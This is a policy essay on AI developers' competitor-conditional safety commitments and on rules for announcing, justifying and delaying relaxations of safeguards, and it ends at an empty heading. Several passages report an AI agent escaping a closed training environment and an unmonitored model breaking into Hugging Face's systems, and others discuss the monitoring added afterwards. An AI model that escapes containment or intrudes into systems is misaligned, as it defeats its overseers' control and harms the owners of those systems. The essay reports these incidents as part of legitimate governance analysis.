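# Public declaration, justification and notice periods before an AI developer relaxes safeguards

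## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many have published promises about the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Some of these promises allow a developer to take fewer precautions if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without those precautions. Lawmakers, or the companies themselves, could require a developer to announce such a change, give reasons for it, and wait a fixed time before it takes effect.

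A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance that a model causes severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of the safeguards it describes deal with malicious users. OpenAI can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor use to catch people who get past the refusals, or give access only to customers it trusts. Others deal with a model that might cause harm on its own, for instance by restricting the model's permissions. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without filters. Holding a model back is also a safeguard. Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that on November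 30, 2026, Anthropic put off a release to give its researchers time to build new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow longer.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI's framework sets capability thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must be in place during development, and development must stop until OpenAI has worked out what they should be. An internal committee makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have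 followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary and as a "living document". The company that makes the commitments can therefore also amend them, and its own staff usually judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

### Why a developer would want an exit

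A competitor-conditional clause lets a developer relax its safeguards because of what a rival has done. The two main arguments for having one need different evidence.

Safeguards take money and time, and a developer that holds a model back may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Competitors are not obliged to match such a step. When OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026, Anthropic held that its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who heads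 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, wants much more restraint, but he too said that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause" (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer falls behind, less responsible ones take the lead and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this is a real collective action problem, meaning that every developer might prefer that all of them hold back, while each still gains by pressing ahead. But the argument also relies on the developer's belief that it is the responsible one, and its competitors may believe the same about themselves.

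The other argument is that restraint protects little once the same capability is available elsewhere. If one company's model refuses to help with a cyberattack and another company's equally capable model agrees, the refusal delays the attacker only by the few minutes it takes to switch. OpenAI argues similarly in its framework that a rival's release without comparable safeguards could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. On this view, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to what others' systems already pose.

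A general appeal to competition leaves out the details that determine how small the marginal risk is. The marginal-risk argument is strong if the rival's model is just as capable in the relevant field, easy to obtain and impossible to withdraw, as a model is once its weights are free to download. It is much weaker if the rival runs the model on its own servers and could quickly add the missing filter. It fails if the rival has left out protection against hacking and the developer responds by dropping its protection against biological weapons. The argument about lost ground does not depend on these details, because a competitor can take a developer's customers whether or not its model has changed the danger to the public. A company under commercial pressure therefore has some reason to present lost business as a change in marginal risk.

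There is also a strategic case for conditional promises. If B knows that A will hold back only as long as B does, B has less to gain by moving first, because any lead will be short. This works only if B believes the threat and A can tell whether B is holding back. If a promise has no exit, people may not expect the company to keep it. Williams and Freund would rather have a developer be honest about its constraints than keep commitments on paper that it will not follow. Their point supports making exits public, but it doesn't settle how easy an exit should be to use.

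### Three ways to relax a safeguard

A relaxation is any step that leaves safeguards weaker than the developer had publicly said they would be. A relaxation can therefore happen even when no existing protection changes.

Anthropic rewrote its framework on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions had implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep risks at an acceptable level. The new version dropped that commitment and moved a demanding security standard, designed to stop governments from stealing model weights, from the company's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, but it did weaken its promise about future ones. Outsiders can spot a rewrite fairly easily by comparing the old and new texts, but they have to read the changes to tell whether the rewrite weakens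 or strengthens the framework. In August 2026, OpenAI described the revision of its own framework as part of a general tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A developer can also depart from its framework in practice without changing the text. For example, a company that has promised to have staff review every suspicious conversation about pathogens within an hour might cut the review team, so that reviews take four days. A less visible way is to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's reasons for its 2026 rewrite was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability level, since the declaration would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. A developer that gave in to such an incentive would interpret ambiguous test results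 as falling below the threshold, and the stronger safeguards would never be required.

A developer may also release one model under weaker safeguards and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose a company has promised misuse filters on every model with dangerous biological knowledge. It has put them on five models but sells the sixth without them because a rival's unfiltered model is taking customers, and it intends to restore them on the seventh. If the company's framework has a clause that lets it relax safeguards in response to competitors, this release may comply with the framework. When OpenAI introduced such a clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model that posed "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The exception could also involve an existing model, since OpenAI's framework treats significant changes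 to a model's conditions of use, such as publishing its weights, as deployments that may require a new assessment.

A law that required an announcement, reasons and a wait whenever a developer amended its safety framework would have applied to Anthropic's rewrite. It would have missed the four-day reviews and the sixth model, although both could harm people sooner than a change to a promise about future security. It would also give developers a reason to change their conduct without changing the text, since they could then avoid the whole procedure. A duty that applies to any relaxation of safeguards, whatever its form, avoids this problem. It is harder to enforce, particularly for departures in practice, which outsiders may learn of only from an audit or an employee.

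### Announcing, explaining and waiting

A declaration is a public statement that the developer is relaxing its safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises that if it uses its competitor-conditional clause, it will "publicly acknowledge that we are making an adjustment". A declaration alone tells customers, regulators, employees and competitors that something has changed, when it changed and whom to ask about it. It does not tell them whether the developer had a good reason, and a sentence about "adjusting our requirements in light of the competitive landscape" might well satisfy the duty to declare.

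A justification consists of the published reasons and evidence for the relaxation. A useful one would identify the rival's system, what it can do and which safeguards it lacks, and would explain how the developer found this out and why its own step adds little risk. An independent laboratory can then test these claims on the rival's model, and the rival can respond. A developer that switches off a filter in March and publishes a full, honest account of its reasons in June has justified the relaxation, but anyone could have used the unfiltered model during those three months.

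A notice period is a fixed time between the declaration and the moment the relaxation takes effect. It requires a declaration, which starts the period, but not a justification. Thirty days' notice without a justification would give the rival time to add the missing safeguards, regulators time to intervene, and companies that expected more attacks time to repair their systems. But the rival would have to guess which gap had prompted the announcement. Waiting also puts the developer at a competitive disadvantage that the other two duties mostly avoid, because for thirty days it bears the cost of its safeguards while its competitor sells without them.

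After-the-fact disclosure means publishing a change once it is in force. It is weaker than a public declaration, a justification or a notice period, but developers do it fairly often. Anthropic has committed to logging all changes to its policy on a web page and in a changelog, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what changed since the previous report, including revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such a record lets outsiders see a pattern develop over several years, and it can contain reasons as good as those in any justification. But it cannot affect the decision, because the developer has already acted and may have benefited before anyone objects. An announcement on the day of the change is a borderline case that counts as a declaration with a notice period of zero.

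### False excuses and chain reactions

The duties must address two dangers. The first is that a developer will use a competitor-conditional clause as a pretext, either when its condition is not met or when the condition is met but is not the real reason. This is tempting because the same company profits from relaxing its safeguards and assesses both the rival's safeguards and its own marginal risk. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had kept the pause commitment in its old policy and relied on the exit clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that the added risk was small even when it was not.

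The second danger is a cascade, in which one developer's relaxation leads others to relax. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the transparency measures that Anthropic introduced with it. Competitor-conditional clauses could make the process nearly automatic. Once developer A has relaxed in response to developer B, A itself lacks comparable safeguards, so developer C may now meet the condition in its own clause. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to slows this process but doesn't stop it, since C could drop to a level just above A's. The two dangers also reinforce each other. Even if A's claim about B was false, C's claim about A can be true, so a single false claim can give every later developer a truthful justification for relaxing.

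The following example illustrates these problems with invented figures in arbitrary units. Developer A announces that its rival, developer B, has released a dangerous model without protection, and that A will therefore relax its own safeguards. Relaxing them is worth 100 to A in sales and competitive position. If outsiders expose the claim about B as false, A loses 400 as customers leave, regulators take an interest and staff resign. Two other developers, C and D, are watching. Each has a competitor-conditional clause and has not yet decided what to do. When A makes the announcement, it knows whether its claim is true, but C and D do not.

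## What company policies and laws now require

How much developer A would have to tell C and D depends on which company A is. OpenAI has a clause written for this situation. Anthropic had one until February 2026, but replaced it with something quite different. California and the European Union regulate changes to safety frameworks whatever the developer's motive. None of these rules requires a developer to wait a fixed time before looser safeguards take effect, and several let it explain the change weeks or months afterwards.

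### OpenAI's competitor clause

The section on marginal risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued on April 15, 2025, allows the company to lower its own required safeguards in a capability area if another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. The areas are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must first be able to "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

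The clause is narrower than a general right to respond to competition. OpenAI could not use it because it was losing customers, or lower its safeguards in one capability area because a rival had neglected another. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival, but this requires little if the rival's safeguards are weak. If the rival has released a model with no filters, even a weak filter is more protective.

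Under the clause, OpenAI does the confirming and judging itself, with no role for any outside body. Its duty to share information is limited to the claim that its safeguards are still better than the rival's. To support that claim, OpenAI would have to reveal something about what the rival lacks, but on a literal reading it need not publish the analysis behind its view that overall risk will hardly change. OpenAI must also acknowledge that it is "making the adjustment", which suggests an announcement at about the time of the change. A post on the day it turns off a filter would probably be enough.

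A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, assesses whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. The group considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how those companies protect them. If a rival's unprotected model has raised that baseline, the group could find weaker safeguards sufficient in this routine assessment, and OpenAI would have no adjustment to acknowledge. The safeguards listed in the framework's appendix would not prevent this, because OpenAI offers them as illustrations and not as a checklist. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments and information about the safeguards on models beyond the High threshold, but it may redact or summarise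 both.

OpenAI could also rewrite the clause. Its leadership decides on amendments after the Safety Advisory Group reviews them, and the board of directors may reverse the decision. No rule requires OpenAI to publish a new version or sets a deadline for publishing one. It announced the 2025 version on the date printed on the document, with a list of changes and reasons for several of them. Two of those changes arguably weakened the older policy. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because it thought the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it prioritised continuous testing by teams that attack its safeguards over safety drills. Readers learned of both changes only after the new policy was finished.

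### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI has since said that it will replace much of this text. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. In its own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises only to "evolve" the framework. It gives no date or draft and does not mention the competitor clause.

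The old framework seems to have stayed in use through the autumn. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, citing the framework announced in April 2025 for the definition. Four weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still "working on a framework" for the written safety arguments it wanted before large training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still uses the old tracked categories and the High and Critical levels. The competitor clause of 2025 is therefore probably still in force, though OpenAI could remove or loosen it in the new version.

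The rewrite also shows how far a published policy can lag behind practice. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but Astra reached that level before the update. When OpenAI announced stricter isolation of its research systems and much wider monitoring in August, it had already made many of the changes. These changes strengthened safeguards, and the company estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the systems being monitored. OpenAI changed its practice first, disclosed the changes second and updated the policy text last, and the framework's update procedure would allow the same order for a change that relaxed safeguards.

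The new monitoring closed a gap that outsiders had also been unable to see. Constantin reported that the unreleased model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had been running without monitoring because OpenAI underestimated what it could do. Nobody had announced that the monitoring was missing, and no rule required OpenAI to do so.

### Anthropic's three approaches to competitors

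Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in September 2023, allowed a substantial loosening of its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help defend against it. A commercial rival with poor filters would not have come close to meeting this condition. Anthropic would loosen the rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

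Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, set a much lower bar. In footnote 17, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the footnote did not commit Anthropic to staying more protective than the other developer. It also did not expressly require Anthropic to publish its evidence about that developer.

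Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed many of the company's earlier commitments, along with the provision that let it abandon them. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations unless other companies do too. One of its remaining unconditional promises covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, the company says it will keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include filters on dangerous requests and access controls for users exempt from the filters. Removing those filters because a rival had none would break the policy unless Anthropic amended it first.

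Competitors now appear mainly in an appendix to version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. The appendix creates a duty for Anthropic when rivals behave well, whereas the old footnote could release Anthropic from a duty when a rival behaved badly. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models (roughly, models able to automate AI research itself) can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their safety and delay its own models until it can. If Anthropic is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk itself. If a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay anything.

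These promises can lapse without an announcement. The duty that depends on all competitors being careful ends if one of them is careless. The duty that comes with being ahead ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the policy does not require it to tell anyone that its belief has changed. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. It is also hard to say whether such a lapse counts as a relaxation, because the safeguards may become weaker than they would have been the month before, yet no weaker than Anthropic had said they would be under the new conditions. A legal duty to declare relaxations would need to cover the lapse of a conditional promise explicitly. Otherwise, developers could avoid declaring a relaxation by writing the circumstances that would allow it into their promises as conditions.

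### What Anthropic must explain, and when

Version 3.4 does ask for detailed reasons in one situation. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and on why it has gone ahead with them. If it has found that the risk from AI systems across the industry is high, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the report must cover four further subjects:

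- what Anthropic knows about the capabilities and safeguards of relevant competitors;
- how the comparison entered into its risk assessment;
- what benefits it sees in keeping its models available or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The Trust elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. This requirement, which OpenAI's clause lacks, means that people who do not run the business day to day see the argument. But they approve the report, not the release of a particular model, and Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. The wording does not settle whether the two bodies must agree before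 the model is released. The argument must appear in the report even if it counts only "partly" towards the decision, but it needs the extra approval only if it plays a "major role", and Anthropic decides which applies.

Anthropic reports departures in practice on a slower timetable. Once it has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report, and address what they mean for the overall level of risk. It may publish an analysis between reports, but must do so only when a model is significantly more capable or an internal model poses significantly greater risks, not when it weakens safeguards on an existing model.

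A Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. Suppose Anthropic publishes one on March 31 that covers its safeguards as of March 1, and it cuts a review team on March 2. The next report is due by September 30, so the public might first read about the cut almost seven months after it happened, and only if Anthropic considered it noteworthy. Staff could learn earlier, and Anthropic has them report suspected breaches of the policy through protected channels. If the company substantiates a staff report involving a material safety risk, it must notify the board, but it only "may" tell the public.

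### From "before" to "on the day"

Changes to the policy itself become public much sooner. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect". Version 3.0 relaxed this wording, and under version 3.4 Anthropic must share the new text "prior to or on its effective date" and record the differences in a changelog.

The practical difference is small, because the earlier promise set no minimum notice period, and Anthropic could have met it by posting the text an hour ahead. Its list of updates suggests that it never used the rule to give real warning, since the entries for versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.0 are dated the day each version took effect. Anthropic has still been fairly open about what changed. It has posted a redline, a copy with every change marked, for most of the recent versions, although the list has none for version 3.0, which changed the most.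 It issued five versions between late February and early July 2026, so anyone who relied on the policy had to keep checking for changes.

Version 2.2 was a small relaxation in the sense used here. Anthropic had promised a security standard for models that could help people make biological and similar weapons, and the only thieves the standard was not meant to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Anthropic argued in the changelog that the main danger from such models came from large numbers of people using them without filters, and that a technique for defeating the filters was a likelier cause of this than theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. This is a substantive argument that an outside expert could dispute. The release schedule happened to give critics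 about a week before the change mattered, because the standard first came into force eight days later, when Claude Opus 4 was released.

Anthropic announced and explained version 3.0, a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on February 24, 2026, the same day it took effect. Critics, including the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on, but the new policy was already in force by then.

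### Conditions hidden in definitions

Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional in more general terms than OpenAI did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not commit to acknowledging when it relied on this condition.

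Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, allowed a similar result through its definition of the highest risk category, which covered models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own no longer did so uniquely and therefore belonged in a lower category, without changing any safeguards or invoking an exit clause.

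A fixed baseline prevents a rival's new release from lowering a model's measured danger. OpenAI measures the help a model gives to a would-be maker of biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic sets its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release can still influence what a company decides to do about the danger, but the company has to make that argument separately, where readers can see it.

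### California's 30 days

Companies wrote all of these promises themselves. Williams and Freund observe that such safety frameworks have since become a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. These laws make parts of the system compulsory, including some duties that apply when a developer changes its framework.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not list what the justification must contain. A developer that weakened its framework on June 1 could wait until July 1 to publish the new version and its reasons. In the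 meantime, outsiders might notice the change in its products without knowing why the developer had made it.

Other provisions apply to relaxations that don't change the framework's text. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and the steps it took under its framework. The company that sold its sixth model without filters would therefore have to publish this report by the day of release. The company that let its reviews of suspicious conversations slip from an hour to four days would have no change to publish. It would violate the Act if its framework promised the faster reviews, and again if it made a materially false statement about its compliance, but the Act could be enforced only after someone discovered the violation.

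California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the duty covers, and a far smaller share for the largest. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's approach closely, takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of this size would not deter a company that could gain a large market by relaxing its safeguards. The laws may work mainly by creating a public record, so most of the pressure would have to come from customers, staff and investors.

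### Which document the law covers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's official framework under California's law and its public summary for the EU. It requires OpenAI to record changes and justifications for material updates in a changelog and publish them within 30 days of the update. OpenAI's legal staff oversee the process, and the company presents material updates to a board at the OpenAI Foundation and another at OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

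The competitor clause is in the Preparedness Framework, not in this document. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI could therefore argue that rewriting the clause changes a voluntary policy, not the framework that California regulates, so the 30-day duty does not apply. Anthropic has made a similar division, explaining in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. At both companies, the statutory duty to justify changes is therefore attached to a different document from the one containing the promises that depend on rivals.

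Despite this separation, OpenAI commits in the legal document not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and makes no exception for what rivals have done. The document also covers disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. If OpenAI used its competitor clause to lower safeguards, it would still have to judge the remaining risk acceptable under the legal document, or amend that document and justify the amendment within 30 days. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, and it could take the rival's model into account.

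### Five business days in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Companies may sign the Code of Practice, which sets out a way to meet these duties. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Signatories must attach a changelog to every update of their safety framework, describing how and why they changed it. They must also give the European Commission's AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it. That deadline is much shorter than California's, and the AI Office generally sees the whole document. The public may see less, because signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could learn of an update in advance if a company confirms it well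 before applying it, but the Code allows companies to do both on the same day.

Developers must also give the AI Office a report on each covered model, and this duty can apply when a developer relaxes a safeguard without changing its framework. OpenAI commits to updating the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Switching off a filter that OpenAI relied on when it accepted those risks would seem to qualify. OpenAI makes the update after completing a new risk assessment, and its framework does not specify a number of days for doing so.

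The possible fines are much larger than California's. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that breach the AI Act up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million. This gives the European duties more weight, but the fines apply only to breaches. A company that relaxed a safeguard would still comply if it kept the remaining risk within acceptable levels and sent in its changelog on the fifth day.

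### How much warning each rule gives

OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's rule on amendments both seem to call for an announcement on the day of the change, and California requires a report no later than the release of a new model. None of the three requires advance notice. Disclosure comes after the change under California's rule on amended frameworks, the European changelog and Anthropic's reporting of changes in practice. Disclosure is slowest for departures in practice, which are also the relaxations that outsiders are least able to detect.

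| Rule | Must the developer declare the change? | Must it give reasons? | When? | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025): use of the competitor clause | Yes | In part: information showing that its safeguards still exceed the rival's | No deadline; wording suggests the time of the change | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025): amendment of the text | No rule | No rule | No rule | None |
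| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023, replaced): extreme emergency | Yes, as far as possible | Yes, as far as possible | No deadline for the public; governments consulted on the decision | None |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025, replaced): use of footnote 17 | Overall level of risk only | In part | No deadline | None |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025, replaced): amendment of the text | Yes | Changelog of differences | Before the change takes effect | None |
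| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026): amendment of the text | Yes | Changelog of differences | On or before the effective date | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026): change in practice | If noteworthy | Effect on the level of risk | Usually in the next Risk Report, up to about seven months later | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026): material update | Yes | Yes | Up to 30 days after | None |
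| California, SB 53: material modification of the framework | Yes | Yes | Up to 30 days after | None |
| EU Code of Practice: update of the framework | To the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Yes, in the changelog | Within five business days of confirming the update | None |

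## Audience costs: why backing away from a public promise can be expensive

Even when a fine is too small to deter a developer from relaxing its safeguards, a duty to declare the change publicly might deter it, if the people who read the declaration impose a larger loss. Political scientists have studied such losses in international crises since the 1990s under the name "audience costs", meaning what leaders lose when people see them back away from a public commitment.

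The idea grew out of Cold War strategy. After 1945 the United States needed other countries to believe that it would go to war to defend its global interests. According to the political scientist Reiter, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed in the 1950s that a state could make such a threat believable by tying its own hands, so that going back on its word became impossible or far too damaging. Schelling's driver in a game of chicken does this by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. A leader who has made a threat publicly may have done something similar.

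### Fearon's model of a crisis

Fearon modelled this idea mathematically in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Two states want the same prize, such as territory, and the dispute is public. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, for instance by moving troops to the border. A leader who backs down loses the prize to the other and also incurs an audience cost, because people at home saw the leader take a stand and abandon it. Fearon assumes that this cost rises as the confrontation goes on.

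*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) restates the model with a prize worth v to each state and a war that costs each state w, after allowing for what it might win. A leader who backs down at time t pays an audience cost of c × t, where c is the rate at which the audience's displeasure grows. Because w is the same whenever war begins, a leader prefers retreat to war only until t = w/c, and after that would rather fight.

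Suppose each of two states would lose 60 in a war. A state that retreats incurs audience costs for each week the confrontation has lasted, at 20 a week for state 1 and 10 a week for state 2. State 1 will therefore not retreat after week three, and state 2 will not retreat after week six. Both leaders know all of this. If the crisis reached the end of week three, state 2 would know that state 1 was going to fight rather than give in. State 2 would then do best to retreat at once and lose 30, since it would lose more by retreating later and 60 by fighting. But state 2 can work this out on the first day, when it can still retreat without audience costs, so it gives in immediately. State 1 takes the prize and loses nothing, because its audience costs would have committed it to fight sooner.

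In Fearon's full model, each leader knows how much war would harm their own side but can only guess how much it would harm the other. Leaders whose side would suffer badly in a war tend to drop out early, while backing down still does them little harm. The longer a rival stays in, the more likely it is that the rival would fight. Leaders can therefore learn from a rival's public escalation, but not from private assurances, which anyone can give without risk. But both sides may become unable to back down before either has learned enough about the other, and then fight a war that at least one of them would have preferred to avoid.

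Özyurt changes one assumption by supposing that some leaders are stubborn and never back down, and that others may imitate them. A bluffing leader has to find it worthwhile to wait another day. Waiting adds c to the audience cost of a later retreat, but if the opponent gives up that day, the leader gains the prize, v, and avoids the audience cost built up over t days, ct. The added cost and the expected gain balance when the opponent gives up at a rate of c/(v + ct) per day. With a prize worth 100 and an audience cost of 10 a day, that rate is about 10 percent on the first day and about 7 percent on the fifth, so bluffers mostly quit early. Özyurt shows that a leader with higher audience costs can do worse in this game if the prize is small compared with the cost of war, or if people already think both sides are likely to be stubborn. The opponent, which has lower audience costs, gives up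 at a faster rate, so if it has not yet given up, it earns a reputation for stubbornness more quickly.

Fearon did not explain why audiences punish a retreat. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, counts at least five premises in Fearon's model: a leader who backs down suffers a penalty beyond losing the prize, this penalty grows with escalation, it can grow large enough to make war preferable, the leader has no other way to coerce the opponent, and the attempt to coerce does not make giving in worse for the opponent. Fearon also suggested that democracies can create larger audience costs than other states, but Slantchev points out that democracy plays no part in the mathematics. The model works for any actor whose audience can hurt it, and in principle that actor could be a company.

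Suppose relaxing its safeguards is worth 100 to developer A, and each time A repeats its promise to customers, staff or lawmakers, it adds 15 to what it would lose by dropping the promise. After seven repetitions the loss would be 105, so A would keep its safeguards. In Fearon's crisis, the point of no retreat leads to war, but here it leads to the outcome the public presumably wants. However, the audience in this simple example punishes every retreat, so A would lose the same 105 whether or not its rival B had really released a dangerous model without protection, and honest relaxations would be deterred as much as pretextual ones.

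### Tying hands and sinking costs

In a later paper, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can back their words with costs. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which they incur only if they fail to follow through. They can also sink costs by spending money at the outset that they cannot recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. In the model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also creates a greater risk of war.

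The three duties differ in how much they rely on sunk costs and how much on tying the developer's hands. A declaration has almost no sunk cost. It matters because the developer tied its hands with the earlier promise, and people learn from the declaration that the developer has dropped that promise and can punish it. A justification has a modest sunk cost, mostly the work of testing the rival's model. Its main effect is to tie the developer's hands again, because the developer publicly makes specific claims about the rival and stands to lose more if they turn out to be wrong. A notice period is largely a sunk cost. If each day of waiting costs the developer one unit in lost business, thirty days cost it 30 units, whether or not its claim about the rival is true.

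This makes waiting a poor test of honesty. A state that pays to mobilise shows how much it cares about the territory. A developer that waits thirty days shows that relaxing safeguards is worth more than 30 to it, but an honest developer and a dishonest one with the same commercial prospects lose the same amount by waiting. The wait would discourage a developer that stood to gain only 20, even if everything it had written about its rival was correct. A published claim about B mainly hurts a developer that has made it up. The case for a notice period therefore depends on what other people can do with the time.

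A notice period can also make a relaxation harder to call off, which its drafters do not want. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observes that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, because the state pays for the troops and also becomes more likely to win if it fights. In his model, unlike Fearon's, a leader may sometimes bluff. Something similar could happen if A, while it waits, tells customers to expect the less restricted model in a month and its sales staff sign contracts. If B then repairs its safeguards on day 20, A would have to disappoint those customers to call off the relaxation. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring the declaration to state that the relaxation will lapse if B adds the missing protection.

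Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Besides tying hands and sinking costs, they discuss costs that a sender pays in instalments and costs paid up front that can later be recovered. The instalment type describes a notice period rather well. One of their examples is Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a product of similar ability. They treat the delay as a costly signal that Anthropic wanted to avoid a rush to market. (Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out.) The delay was also an early case of restraint that depended on rivals. Anthropic gave up early customers by waiting, which gave observers some evidence of its priorities but did not oblige it to wait next time.

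### Do people punish broken promises?

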